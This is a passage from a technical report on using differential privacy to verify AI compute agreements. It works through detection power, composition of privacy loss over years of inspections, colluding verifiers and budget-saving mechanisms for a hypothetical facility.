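The reverse inequality has to hold only if the replacement is also sensitive.

For AI verification, the policy could label compliant jobs as sensitive and forbidden jobs as non-sensitive. Let D be a compliant month and D′ the same month with one forbidden job. Ordinary differential privacy limits the verifier through two inequalities. The first, 1 − β ≤ e^ε × α, no longer applies. The second, 1 − β ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α), still applies, and at ε = 1 it allows a detection probability of up to 63.6 percent.

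The verifier can get almost all of this without false alarms. In one of the paper's methods, the facility releases each non-sensitive record truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε) and withholds everything else. On average, it would release the records of 63 percent of forbidden jobs at ε = 1 and about 9.5 percent at ε = 0.1. Another method subtracts exponential random noise of scale 1/ε from the number of non-sensitive records and releases the result. A result above zero proves that at least one job was forbidden, provided screening makes no mistakes. If k jobs were forbidden, either method detects a violation with probability 1 − e^(−kε), the most that the one-sided guarantee allows without false alarms.

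| Forbidden jobs | Ordinary Laplace noise, ε = 1, 1% false alarms | One-sided noise, ε = 1, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 97.7% | 99.9% |

At ε = 0.1, the verifier needs 30 forbidden jobs for 95 percent detection, compared with 63 under ordinary Laplace noise.

The facility withholds some non-sensitive records to prevent what Doudalis and colleagues call an exclusion attack. If a building's tracking system reports everyone's location except in the smokers' lounge, a missing report reveals that the person is there. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that with random withholding, a missing record no longer proves that it was sensitive. But in the hypothetical facility, a missing record suggests only that the job complied, which the developer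 presumably wants the verifier to believe. The parties could therefore release every forbidden record and raise detection to 100 percent.

Exclusion attacks matter more if the policy labels a secret project's jobs as sensitive and everything else as non-sensitive. A developer that published the logs of all its other jobs would reveal the project's size through the gaps. Random withholding can hide one secret job, but it can't hide a whole project, because the proof assumes that the attacker knows of no connection between records. Suppose an observer knows that ten jobs belong together. If they were non-sensitive, the chance that all ten would be missing at ε = 1 would be about 1 in 22,000, so an observer who saw none of them would conclude that they were secret.

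### Searching for violators without exposing everyone else

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) studies an agency that searches a social network for members of a target group, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. Everyone else is protected. The agency can see the network, but it must investigate people one at a time to find out who is a target, and it lacks the resources to investigate everyone.

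Their definition treats two networks as neighbours if they have the same targets and differ only in the links of one protected person. It makes no promise about who is a target or about links between targets. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a known target and investigate the people linked to the targets found so far. Continue until all the remaining neighbours turn out to be protected. This finds every target connected to the first one through other targets.
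2. To find a separate group, score everyone not yet investigated by how close they are to the known targets, for instance by the number of shared contacts.
3. Add Laplace noise to the scores and investigate people in the resulting order until another target turns up. Then return to the first step.

The output is the list of targets. The first step needs no noise, because the group it finds depends only on links between targets. Finding k groups uses (k − 1)ε of the privacy budget, however many people the agency investigates.

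Experiments on a network of 235,710 film actors, with simulated targets, added noise with a scale of 20 to the number of shared contacts. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search did nearly as well as the search without noise. It fell further behind when there were several large groups. When the targets were scattered in small groups, both searches found few of them. In all three cases, the private search at most doubled the probability of any outcome a protected person might fear. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that noise would destroy the signal if targets were only slightly closer to known targets than protected people were.

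In an AI facility, the search could start from a confirmed forbidden job and follow links such as shared model files, datasets or customer accounts. But the agency in this model sees the entire network, and the guarantee covers only what others can infer from its list. An AI developer needs protection from the verifier itself, so the search would have to run inside the sealed environment, and only the list of confirmed violations could leave.

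A facility that can check every job doesn't need this noise. Kearns and colleagues note that investigating everyone and listing the targets causes no privacy loss, because it doesn't use the private links. Investigating every person would be too expensive and intrusive, but automatically screening 10,000 jobs might be feasible. The noisy search is therefore useful mainly for checks that are too demanding to run on every job, such as re-running the job.

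### What a false alarm exposes

All these guarantees depend on a judgement about who complied. A compliant developer that fails the test could therefore lose the protection it was promised, depending on why it failed.

In the warhead protocol, a false alarm caused by chance reveals nothing about the design, because the unusual count came from the same distribution as the count of every other valid item. Glaser and colleagues propose retesting every flagged item. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, a genuine warhead would fail three independent tests only once in 8,000 attempts. Retesting takes time and gives fakes more chances to pass. A fake that fails each test 99 percent of the time would pass at least one of three about 3 percent of the time.

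The objection is right about faults, since a misaligned genuine warhead exposes part of its design even though its owner did nothing wrong. Glaser and Goldston propose photographing the detectors but leaving the film undeveloped while the host examines the detectors privately. If the detectors show nothing sensitive, the host releases them to the inspector, who compares them with the photographs. The host can't alter the result unnoticed, but it can refuse to release it, whether to protect a design or to hide cheating. The parties would therefore need to agree on how many refusals to tolerate, similar to the budget for failed releases that Cankaya proposes.

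For AI records, the likely fault is a screening error. If screening wrongly marks 1 percent of jobs, releasing each marked record with probability 63 percent would expose the full records of about 63 innocent jobs a month. Adding one-sided noise to the count would expose no individual records, but a released count above zero would no longer prove a violation. The verifier would again need a threshold and have to accept some false alarms.

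A developer could accept an exact verdict but insist on ordinary differential privacy for any figures released after a "fail". The verifier would learn less from those figures, but the privacy protection they give each job would hold even if the screening had misjudged that job.

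## How privacy loss adds up over years of inspections

One noised release can protect a job well, but an agreement may run for years. Suppose the hypothetical facility runs the same 10,000 jobs for five years, each a long-running service for one customer. Every month it releases the number of rule-breaking jobs with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 1. If that number never changes, the verifier can average the 60 releases, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √60, from 1.41 jobs to 0.18. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number then gives the exact count about 99 percent of the time, and an exact count can reveal a single job.

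This calculation and the others for the facility below are new. They assume, unless stated otherwise, that screening makes no mistakes.

### Averaging and subtraction

*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) examines the algorithm behind TableBuilder, a tool for querying the Australian Bureau of Statistics' data. The algorithm adds random noise within fixed limits to each answer. On a synthetic dataset, an attack recovered the true values by averaging many answers. The paper recommends scaling the noise to the number of queries allowed, as a privacy budget does.

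A system can resist the simplest version of the attack by giving the same noised answer whenever someone repeats a question, but an attacker can reword the question. *Diffix Elm* (2022) calculates that if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and changes with the wording, about 25 versions of a question reveal the exact count with 99 percent precision. Diffix counters this with a second layer of noise that stays the same when only the wording changes.

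Repeated releases of a figure can leak information even when the figure changes. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that regularly receives the number of staff getting prenatal care. If the number rises on the day someone joins, the employer learns that the new employee is pregnant. A verifier at an AI facility could similarly compare the counts before and after a particular customer arrived. Adding independent noise to each count hides the difference, but every further count weakens that protection.

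### Four ways to add up the loss

Composition is the rule for combining the privacy losses of several releases. Basic composition simply adds them:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

With independent noise, the probability of a series of k releases is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one job can multiply each of these by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the product by at most e^(kε). Sixty releases at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of 6.0. In the worst case, an observer who started at even odds on a fact about one job could become 99.8 percent confident of it.

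Steinke shows that no better rule is possible if δ must be zero. But with Laplace noise, the loss is certain to reach its maximum only if all 60 random draws fall on the same side, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^18. The other three rules allow a small δ to exclude such rare outcomes.

They treat the privacy loss as a random quantity. For a released value y and neighbouring datasets D and D′, the loss is

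Z = ln(Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y]).

The values of Z add up across independent releases. Each one lies between −ε and ε, but its average is at most ε²/2 because positive and negative losses largely cancel. After 60 releases at ε = 0.1, the maximum total loss is 6, but the average is at most 0.3, with a standard deviation of at most 0.77.

The original advanced composition theorem, as Kairouz and colleagues state it, uses this cancellation. For k releases that each satisfy ε-differential privacy, it gives

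ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million for the whole series, the result is about 4.7. If each release also has its own δ, those values add to the total δ.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a slightly lower figure. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, define it by a single parameter, ρ, which requires that for every t ≥ 0 the average of e^(tZ) is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ). This keeps large losses about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The accounting takes three steps:

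1. Convert each ε-differentially private release to ρ = ε²/2, which is 0.005 at ε = 0.1.
2. Add the values of ρ, which gives 0.3 for 60 releases.
3. Convert back with ε_total = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which gives about 4.4.

For Gaussian noise, the rule is exact. Dong and colleagues prove that releases with parameters μ₁ to μ_k are together as revealing as one release with

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

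The table compares the four rules. The Gaussian row uses noise with a standard deviation of 14.1 jobs, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, and converts μ_total to an ε at the same δ.

| Rule | 12 releases | 60 releases | 300 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 1.2 | 6.0 | 30 |
| Advanced composition | 1.9 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| Zero-concentrated | 1.9 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise of equal size | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

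Basic composition gives a lower total than the next two rules for about the first 30 releases. All the rules give valid upper limits, so the parties can use whichever is lowest.

Kairouz and colleagues also found the best possible bound for releases that all have the same ε and δ. For 60 releases at ε = 0.1, it is about 3.55. The facility therefore leaks less than the figures of 4.4 and 4.7 imply, and a developer that relied on them would add more noise than it needs to meet its guarantee. When the parameters differ between releases, the exact bound is intractable to compute in general, but good approximations exist. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes even tighter bounds for mechanisms that also satisfy a limit on total variation distance.

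When ε per release is small, Laplace noise needs about twice the variance of Gaussian noise to give the same protection over a long series of releases. An attacker can exploit the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution by taking the median of the releases instead of the mean. For 60 releases at ε = 0.1, the median is off by about 1.4 jobs and the mean by about 1.8. Kairouz and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise is not special for repeated releases, since other kinds provide the same privacy with similar variances. They are right about how fast the noise must grow with the number of releases, but the twofold difference in variance matters here.

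### Sixty inspections on a fixed budget

Suppose the parties agree on Gaussian noise and a total μ of 1 over five years. Dong and colleagues call that level borderline private, and it corresponds to an ε of about 4.9 at a δ of one in a million. With 60 equal inspections, each can have

μ = 1/√60 ≈ 0.129,

so the noise on each monthly count has a standard deviation of 7.7 jobs.

Detecting a violation 95 percent of the time at a 1 percent false alarm rate requires kμ to reach 3.97. A violation present at only one inspection must therefore include at least 31 jobs (3.97/0.129 = 30.8) to be detected at that rate.

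The verifier would then raise a false alarm in 1 percent of compliant months, so 45 percent of compliant developers would face at least one over the five years. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 60 tests at 1 percent, each test must have a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/60), or about 0.017 percent. The threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.59 standard deviations, and the smallest detectable one-off violation rises to 40.5 jobs, which rounds up to 41.

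If a violation continues through every inspection, the verifier can average the releases. The average of all 60 has noise with a standard deviation of 1 job, the same as a single release that used the whole budget of μ = 1. The verifier can then detect a violation as small as four forbidden jobs a month with 95 percent probability.

The next table compares different numbers of inspections, with the total μ fixed at 1. Each release gives the number of jobs that broke the rule since the previous inspection, so even infrequent inspections cover every month.

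| Inspections in five years | Noise per release (standard deviation) | Persistent violation | One-off violation, 1% false alarms per test | One-off violation, 1% false alarms over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 jobs | 4 jobs | 4 jobs | 4 jobs |
| 5 (yearly) | 2.2 jobs | 4 jobs | 9 jobs | 11 jobs |
| 20 (quarterly) | 4.5 jobs | 4 jobs | 18 jobs | 23 jobs |
| 60 (monthly) | 7.7 jobs | 4 jobs | 31 jobs | 41 jobs |
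| 260 (weekly) | 16.1 jobs | 4 jobs | 65 jobs | 91 jobs |

Frequent inspection therefore makes one-off violations harder to detect. Yearly inspections can detect a one-off violation less than a third the size of the smallest one that monthly inspections can detect, but the verifier may not learn of it for almost a year. For a brief but dangerous training run, that delay could matter more than the extra sensitivity.

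### Why the persistent violation costs nothing extra

The privacy loss Z is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the same quantity a verifier uses to weigh evidence. Steinke makes this connection by citing the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which no test can outperform one that compares this ratio with a threshold. The developer therefore measures lost privacy the same way the verifier measures evidence, but the developer is concerned with what the releases reveal about one job, while the verifier wants to know whether k jobs broke the rule.

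With Gaussian noise, each inspection adds an average of μ²/2 to the privacy loss for one job that is present at every inspection, and k²μ²/2 to the evidence of a violation involving k such jobs. After T inspections, both totals are T times as large, so the evidence is still k² times the loss. A budget that limits Tμ² to 1 therefore limits the evidence to k²/2, however many inspections the parties hold. A violation present at only one inspection adds k²μ²/2 once, which is at most k²/(2T) under the same budget, so the number of jobs needed for detection grows with √T.

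The verifier doesn't get this evidence immediately. At 60 monthly inspections with a total μ of 1, the wait for a 95 percent chance of detection depends strongly on the size of the violation:

| Forbidden jobs every month | Months of releases needed |
|---|---|
| 31 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 38 |
| 4 | 60 |

These waiting times apply to a single test at the end of the period. A verifier that repeated the test every month would need a higher threshold to avoid accumulating false alarms.

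A cheater who needs a fixed amount of forbidden work is less likely to be caught if they spread it out. If they ran 31 forbidden jobs in one month, the verifier would catch them 95 percent of the time. If they ran one in each of 31 months, a test on the five-year average would catch them only about 4 percent of the time. Averaging helps against a persistent violation because the total amount of forbidden work is larger.

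Averaging removes only errors that change from month to month. If screening wrongly marks a long-running service, it may make the same mistake in all 60 months. A verifier that assumed too low an error rate would then become steadily more confident that a compliant developer was cheating.

Privacy loss matches the evidence only if the accounting rule follows the actual distribution of losses. Suppose the developer requires a total of ε = 1 over five years, with δ = 0. Basic composition then allows only ε = 1/60 per inspection, which gives the Laplace noise a scale of 60 jobs. A one-off violation has to include 373 jobs to be detected, compared with seven in a single inspection at ε = 1. A persistent violation has to include about 33 jobs at each inspection. The extra noise protects against the unlikely case where nearly all 60 draws fall on the same side, so accepting a tiny δ could greatly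 improve detection with very little loss of privacy.

### Queries chosen along the way

A verifier will often choose its next question after seeing the last answer, and the composition theorems allow for this. Kairouz and colleagues let an attacker choose each query, mechanism and pair of neighbouring databases in response to earlier results. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) likewise finds that assuming independent mechanisms doesn't improve the bound. But each release must use fresh, independent noise, and its privacy guarantee must hold whatever the earlier answers were.

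The loss adds up only for units that appear in more than one release. If the guarantee protects single jobs and every job runs in only one month, each job affects one monthly count, so 60 releases at ε = 0.1 leave each job's total ε at 0.1. The same paper extends this rule, which applies to separate parts of a dataset, to queries chosen adaptively. The loss does add up when the secret is a customer, a project or a model that lasts for years, and those are probably the secrets the developer cares about most.

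Ordinary composition theorems let the verifier choose its questions as it goes, but the privacy parameters must be fixed in advance. This may not suit an investigation, because a verifier that sees a suspicious count may want a more precise one. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduces two tools for this case. A filter stops releases before their total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, and an odometer keeps a running total of the loss without a fixed budget. The paper shows that filters can match ordinary composition bounds up to constant factors, while its odometer's bounds are sometimes slightly worse.

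According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), Gaussian differential privacy has valid filters of this kind. The verifier can vary μ from one release to the next and stop before the sum of μ² passes the limit. With a total μ of 1, 30 monthly inspections use half the budget. One precise follow-up at μ = 0.5 uses another quarter, as much as 15 monthly inspections. The remaining quarter is enough for only 15 more months.

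A developer could use up the privacy budget early by provoking follow-ups with suspicious but lawful work, then cheat once it has run out. The parties could hold back part of the budget for later years or set aside a separate one for investigations, which would still count towards the total privacy loss. Most privacy filters deduct an amount from the budget based on each release's noise settings. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) reports some benefit from also considering the released values.

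### Several statistics at each visit

If one job can affect several statistics, releasing them all at once also adds to the loss. For Gaussian noise, Steinke gives an exact rule based on the combined sensitivity,

Δ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_d²),

where Δ₁ to Δ_d are the most that one job can change each of the d statistics. Suppose the facility releases five statistics every month, and one job can change all of them by their full sensitivity. To stay within the same monthly budget, the noise on each has to be √5, or 2.2, times as large. A violation that appears in only one statistic must then include nine jobs if it is persistent and 69 if it is one-off, instead of four and 31.

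Privacy loss is lower when each job is counted in only one statistic. In a table that sorts jobs into 20 types, moving one job to a different type lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The combined sensitivity is √2, rather than the √20 it would be if one job could change all 20 counts by 1, and it stays at √2 if the table has more types. A verifier could therefore get a detailed breakdown with less privacy loss than several overlapping totals would cause. It should still leave out any statistic that it doesn't expect to use.

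### Verifiers who pool their results

An agreement may involve inspectors from several states, and the developer cannot assume that they will keep their results private. If four verifiers each receive releases with independent noise and a total μ of 1, their pooled results have a total μ of 2. Someone who started with even odds about one job could then guess correctly at best 84 percent of the time, instead of 69 percent. At a δ of one in a million, ε would rise from about 4.9 to 11.

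*DProvDB* (2023) addresses this problem for databases with several analysts. It tracks the privacy loss to each analyst separately and also limits the total in the worst case, where they all collude or one adversary compromises them all. For AI verification, the worst case seems the safer assumption, because allied intelligence services already share information.

Giving every verifier the same noised figure avoids the extra loss, since four copies of a number reveal no more than one. The parties can also give different verifiers different levels of precision. The facility could release a count with Gaussian noise to the most trusted verifier, then add more noise to that release for the others. Pooling the copies would reveal nothing beyond the most precise one. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) calls this property collusion resistance, which requires that the combined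 loss for any group of analysts not exceed the largest ε assigned to one member.

With shared noise, the verifiers can't reduce the error by comparing results, and one unlucky draw affects them all. If they had four independent releases, they could average the results and halve the noise, as they could with four months of releases. Sharing noise also works only if the verifiers want the same statistic. If one asks about forbidden jobs and another about training compute, the privacy losses combine in the usual way for any job that affects both answers.

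### Secrets that lose value with time

A fixed budget eventually runs out, and the parties may be tempted to start a new one. According to *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024), in the worst case this multiplies the privacy loss by the number of refreshes, for example if the new releases reuse old data. With Gaussian noise, μ grows more slowly. Four successive five-year budgets with a μ of 1 each add up to a μ of 2 for a service that runs for all 20 years, the same as when four verifiers pool independent results.

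Refreshing the budget does less harm when the secret concerns finished work. A training run that ended before the new period began loses no more privacy as long as later statistics leave it out. A developer may also care less about that run after several years, once competitors have developed better methods. The paper studies a guarantee that reflects this by gradually weakening each data item's protection as it ages. The faster the protection weakens, the smaller the errors in the released counts can be.

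Old records can contain secrets that are still current, which creates a difficulty for the verifier. A three-year-old log might describe an architecture that the developer still uses or a customer that it still serves. The parties would have to decide which secrets expire, and a developer would have reason to claim that very few do.

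## Ways to make a fixed privacy budget last

Some mechanisms lose less privacy than adding fresh noise to every monthly figure. They rely on assumptions about the data, such as that alarms are rare or that a figure seldom changes, which a developer may fail to meet or may break on purpose. The figures for the hypothetical facility are again new calculations that assume perfect screening.

### Running totals

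Suppose an agreement caps the training compute a facility may use over five years, and the facility reports its running total every month. The privacy guarantee protects one piece of work of 72,000 chip-hours. A piece finished in the first month counts towards all 60 totals, so adding separate noise to each total draws on the privacy budget 60 times for that piece. The facility could instead add noise to each month's usage and let the verifier sum the results. Each piece then affects only one release, but the sum includes the error from every month so far.

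The binary tree mechanism is an alternative for long series. Dwork and colleagues and Chan, Shi and Song introduced it independently in 2010, according to *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026). The facility adds noise to the totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 months. The running total for month 7 is the sum of three noised totals, for months 1 to 4, months 5 and 6, and month 7. Over 60 months, each piece falls into at most six blocks, and each running total is the sum of at most five noised totals.

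The tree is a special case of matrix factorisation. If x lists the monthly usage, the running totals are Tx, where the matrix T has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above. The facility splits T into a product LR and releases

L(Rx + z),

where z is the noise. R determines how far one piece can move the noised quantities, and L determines how much noise reaches each total. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on the month-60 total, in pieces.

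| Method | Laplace noise, total ε = 1 | Gaussian noise, total μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every running total | 84.9 | 7.7 |
| Noised monthly usage, added up | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| Binary tree | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Factorisation with L = R | 19.0 | 2.4 |

With Gaussian noise and the last method, the verifier could detect a total that is ten pieces above the cap 95 percent of the time, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Ten pieces are 0.17 percent of what the facility could do in five years. If the verifier instead added up the noised monthly figures, the total would have to be 31 pieces above the cap to be detected as reliably. The last method also shows the verifier the developer's total compute almost exactly, so it suits only a developer whose secrets involve amounts of compute much smaller than the total.

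Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026) warn in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* that factorisations designed for Gaussian noise scale badly when δ has to be zero. For Laplace noise, they give the tree's largest squared error over n releases as about 2(log₂ n)³/ε². Adding up noised monthly figures gives 2n/ε², so by these formulas the plain tree has the smaller error only after about 1,000 releases. Their own factorisation lowers the 2 in the tree's formula to 0.0778, so it should beat adding up monthly figures after far fewer releases, although the formula omits terms that could matter over only 60 months.

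Future improvements will probably reduce the error by a constant factor, because Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no mechanism can beat the tree's rate of growth for the expected largest error in the series, even if it sees all the records in advance. According to *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2022), factorisation reduces the mean squared error of the Gaussian tree by a factor of about 10. *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (2026) notes that mechanisms with such gains are often less efficient, but that should hardly matter for 60 monthly totals.

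*Constant matters* (2022) criticises the tree because its error jumps from one release to the next. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the standard deviation is 19 pieces in month 31, whose total needs five blocks, and 8.5 in month 32, whose total needs one. A large error in the block for the first 32 months also stays in every total from month 32 onwards, so the verifier could wrongly suspect a compliant developer for years. If the protected unit is a customer who buys compute every month, that customer appears in every block, so the tree loses its advantage.

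### Paying only for alarms

A verifier may not need a figure every month if it only wants to know when the count of forbidden jobs is too high. The sparse vector technique answers that question and charges mainly for the alarms. In the version that Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, recommend, the parties choose a threshold and a maximum number of alarms, c. The facility then does the following:

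1. Draw Laplace noise with scale 2Δ/ε and add it to the threshold. Keep this draw for the whole period.
2. Each month, add fresh Laplace noise with scale 4cΔ/ε to the count.
3. Release "above" or "below", without the count.
4. Stop after c answers of "above".

Because the threshold is noisy, all the "below" answers together use the privacy budget only once. Suppose changing one long-running job raises every monthly count by 1. Raising the noisy threshold by 1 as well would keep every "below" answer at least as likely as before, and under the Laplace distribution the shifted threshold is at most e^(ε/2) times less likely than the original. The same shift works for every "below" answer, so 60 of them use no more of the budget than one. It doesn't work for "above" answers, so the noise for those has to grow with c.

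The next table compares this technique, with c = 1, to releasing a noised count every month. Both satisfy ε = 1 with δ = 0 over five years, and both have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in that time.

| Violation | Noised count every month | Sparse vector technique |
|---|---|---|
| Present in one month only | 619 jobs | 44 jobs |
| Present in all 60 months | about 33 jobs | 26 jobs |

The 44 jobs are close to the 41 needed with Gaussian noise under a budget of μ = 1, a much weaker guarantee (ε of about 4.9). For persistent violations, Gaussian noise under that weaker guarantee is far better, because the verifier can average the releases and detect a violation of only four jobs a month, while a string of "below" answers leaves little to average.

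An error bound follows from the two noise scales. With probability at least 1 − β, the technique correctly answers every one of n questions, up to the last permitted alarm, whose true count is further from the threshold than

[4c ln(2n/β) + 2 ln(2/β)] × Δ/ε.

For 60 months, c = 1, ε = 1 and β = 5 percent, this distance is 39 jobs. Asking ten times as many questions raises it only to 48. Allowing more alarms has a much larger effect, and with c = 5, the smallest one-off violation in the table rises from 44 jobs to 207.

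The technique therefore works badly if alarms are common. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) calculates a bound of about 450 on ε for one version in a demanding statistical test, which amounts to no privacy. At an AI facility, frequent screening errors could use up the permitted alarms even if the developer complied. The facility also draws the threshold noise only once, so a developer that learned the draw would know for the whole period how lenient the threshold was.

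Lyu and colleagues compare six published versions of the sparse vector technique and find that four do not give the privacy they claim. One adds no noise to the counts, another allows unlimited alarms, and a third leaves c, the limit on alarms, out of the noise on the counts. The third version's real privacy loss is (1 + 6c)/4 times the stated ε, or about 75 times at c = 50. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had already tried to prove that versions without a limit on alarms were not private, but Lyu and colleagues found a mistake in the proof.

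The remaining faulty version, which a verifier would be most tempted to use, publishes the noised count that set off the alarm. *LightDP* (2016) traces this error to an influential set of lecture notes from 2011. The fix is to draw new noise for the count before publishing it and to deduct the privacy loss from the budget.

If the verifier can wait until the end of the year and wants to know only which months looked worst, Lyu and colleagues recommend the exponential mechanism over the sparse vector technique. It picks months at random, favoring those with higher counts, and was more accurate in their experiments.

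### Reusing the same noise

A facility can also keep releasing the same noised figure for as long as the true figure stays the same, so an attacker can't remove the noise by averaging. Google used this idea to collect statistics from the Chrome browser, as Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova describe in *RAPPOR* (2014). The browser randomises its answer to a question once, stores the result, and bases all later reports on it. It adds a second layer of noise to each report so that nobody can use the stored answer to track the user. Someone who collects enough reports eventually learns the stored answer, but not the true one.

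If the facility's count never changed, the facility could spend its whole budget of μ = 1 on the first release. The noise would have a standard deviation of one job, and the verifier could catch four forbidden jobs in the first month. If the facility instead added fresh noise each month, the verifier would need all 60 months to reach that precision.

Reusing a stored noisy answer leaks information when the count changes. If the release moves from 13.08 to 11.4, the verifier knows for certain that the true count changed, though not whether it rose or fell. If only one customer's jobs changed that month, the release has exposed an event that differential privacy was supposed to hide, and no finite ε bounds the loss. Erlingsson and colleagues say that reuse is fully effective only if the value stays constant or changes in an uncorrelated way. In their simple example, a value alternates between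 a and b, and an attacker learns the stored noisy answer for each and can see when the value switches. If the facility's count alternated because one customer ran a job every other month, the verifier would see that pattern too.

The parties could refresh the figure on fixed dates, which hides the timing of changes but leaves the verifier with an old figure between dates. They could also use the sparse vector technique to test whether the true figure has drifted too far from the last release, and release a new figure only if it has. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar procedure for answering database queries from past answers. If the parties allow for four refreshes after the first release, each of the five releases can have μ = 0.45, and the verifier can catch nine forbidden jobs.

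Reusing noise until the count changes also lets the developer manipulate the result. It can add or remove one job to get a new draw, repeat this until the noise lowers the reported count enough to hide a violation, and then keep the count steady. Drawing new noise only on fixed dates would prevent this.

### Letting the verifier choose as it goes

A privacy filter stops releases before they exceed a total budget. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* proves that a filter can work by putting the parameters used so far into the formula for basic composition, which adds up the values of ε, but not into the formula for advanced composition. The advanced formula assumes that the parameters were fixed beforehand. A verifier who decides after each answer whether to ask for another, and how precise it should be, can cause more privacy loss than that formula allows for.

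Later filters have closed most of the gap. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) constructs filters that essentially match advanced composition. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, explain that choosing parameters along the way adds no privacy loss under basic or Gaussian accounting, but can under exact accounting, which gives the tightest totals. A filter that uses exact accounting with an (ε, δ) budget can exceed that budget, although they prove that the excess is limited to a slowly growing factor. For a treaty, Gaussian noise seems the safer choice, because the verifier can still choose parameters along the way and the total remains easy to check.

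Suppose the total μ is 1 and each routine monthly count uses μ = 0.1. Sixty counts use 0.6 of the permitted sum of squares, which leaves 0.4 for follow-ups. The verifier could use that for one follow-up precise enough to catch seven forbidden jobs, or for four that could each catch 13. Reserving that 0.4 raises the smallest one-off violation that a routine count can catch from 31 jobs to 40. This seems worthwhile if the verifier usually has another reason, such as an informer's report, to suspect a particular month.

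Odometers would suit an agreement without an end date, but their bound can be looser than a filter's by a factor of up to √(log log n), where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records, this factor is about 1.5, ignoring constants.

Giving each verifier its own filter creates another problem. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Big Bird* that separate budgets can fail even if the parties never share their results, because new data may depend on answers that others received. For example, one state's inspection might prompt a developer to move a customer's jobs to another cluster, and the next state's figures would then reveal something about the first state's answer. In their model, the extra leakage grows in proportion to the number of parties. They recommend one budget for everyone, but any party could then use it all up, so the inspecting states would also need quotas.

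### What happens when a budget renews

Companies that collect data for years have often renewed the privacy budget instead of making a fixed one last. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered Apple's software to find its unpublished settings. Each item sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, but the settings allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses, including emoji and new words. Unused budget carried over, so the total allowed was 16 times the number of days since the user opted in, or about 29,000 after five years. One of the four uses was apparently not yet active on Macs, so the maximum there was 6 a day. Apple may have changed these settings since.

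Attribution, a draft web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases, gives each period, such as a week, its own budget. Tholoniat and colleagues report that the draft reached wide review by August 2026. The browser draws on a period's budget only if that period contains a relevant advertisement, and sends empty reports once the budget is gone. The guarantee covers only one device's activity within a single period, so it does not extend to the owner's activity over several years.

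Differential privacy guarantees are hard to compare without common standards. In March 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which it hopes will make organisations think about these guarantees more consistently.

If a customer or service stays at the facility for five years, a budget of μ = 1 that renews monthly adds up to μ = 7.7. An observer who started from even odds could then guess a fact about that customer or service correctly more than 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if μ = 1 covered the whole five years. The developer can therefore learn very little from a monthly figure alone about how well an agreement protects its long-lasting secrets.

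### A noisy screen and an exact check

Another way to save the budget is to use a cheap, noisy count as a screen and examine the exact records only after an alarm. Suppose the screen has a 1 percent false alarm rate. Over 60 months, a compliant developer should expect

60 × 0.01 = 0.6 exact disclosures.

The developer has a 55 percent chance of no checks, a 33 percent chance of one, and a 12 percent chance of two or more. If each check opens a full month of 10,000 records, the developer exposes an average of 6,000 of its 600,000 monthly records.

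With a total μ of 1, the noisy screen catches a one-off violation of 31 jobs 95 percent of the time. Opening the records of one month in a hundred at random would cause the same 0.6 disclosures but catch a one-off violation only 1 percent of the time. The screen can also catch smaller violations if they continue. Ten forbidden jobs in a month set off the alarm about 15 percent of the time, so a developer that ran ten every month would have an 86 percent chance of an exact check within a year.

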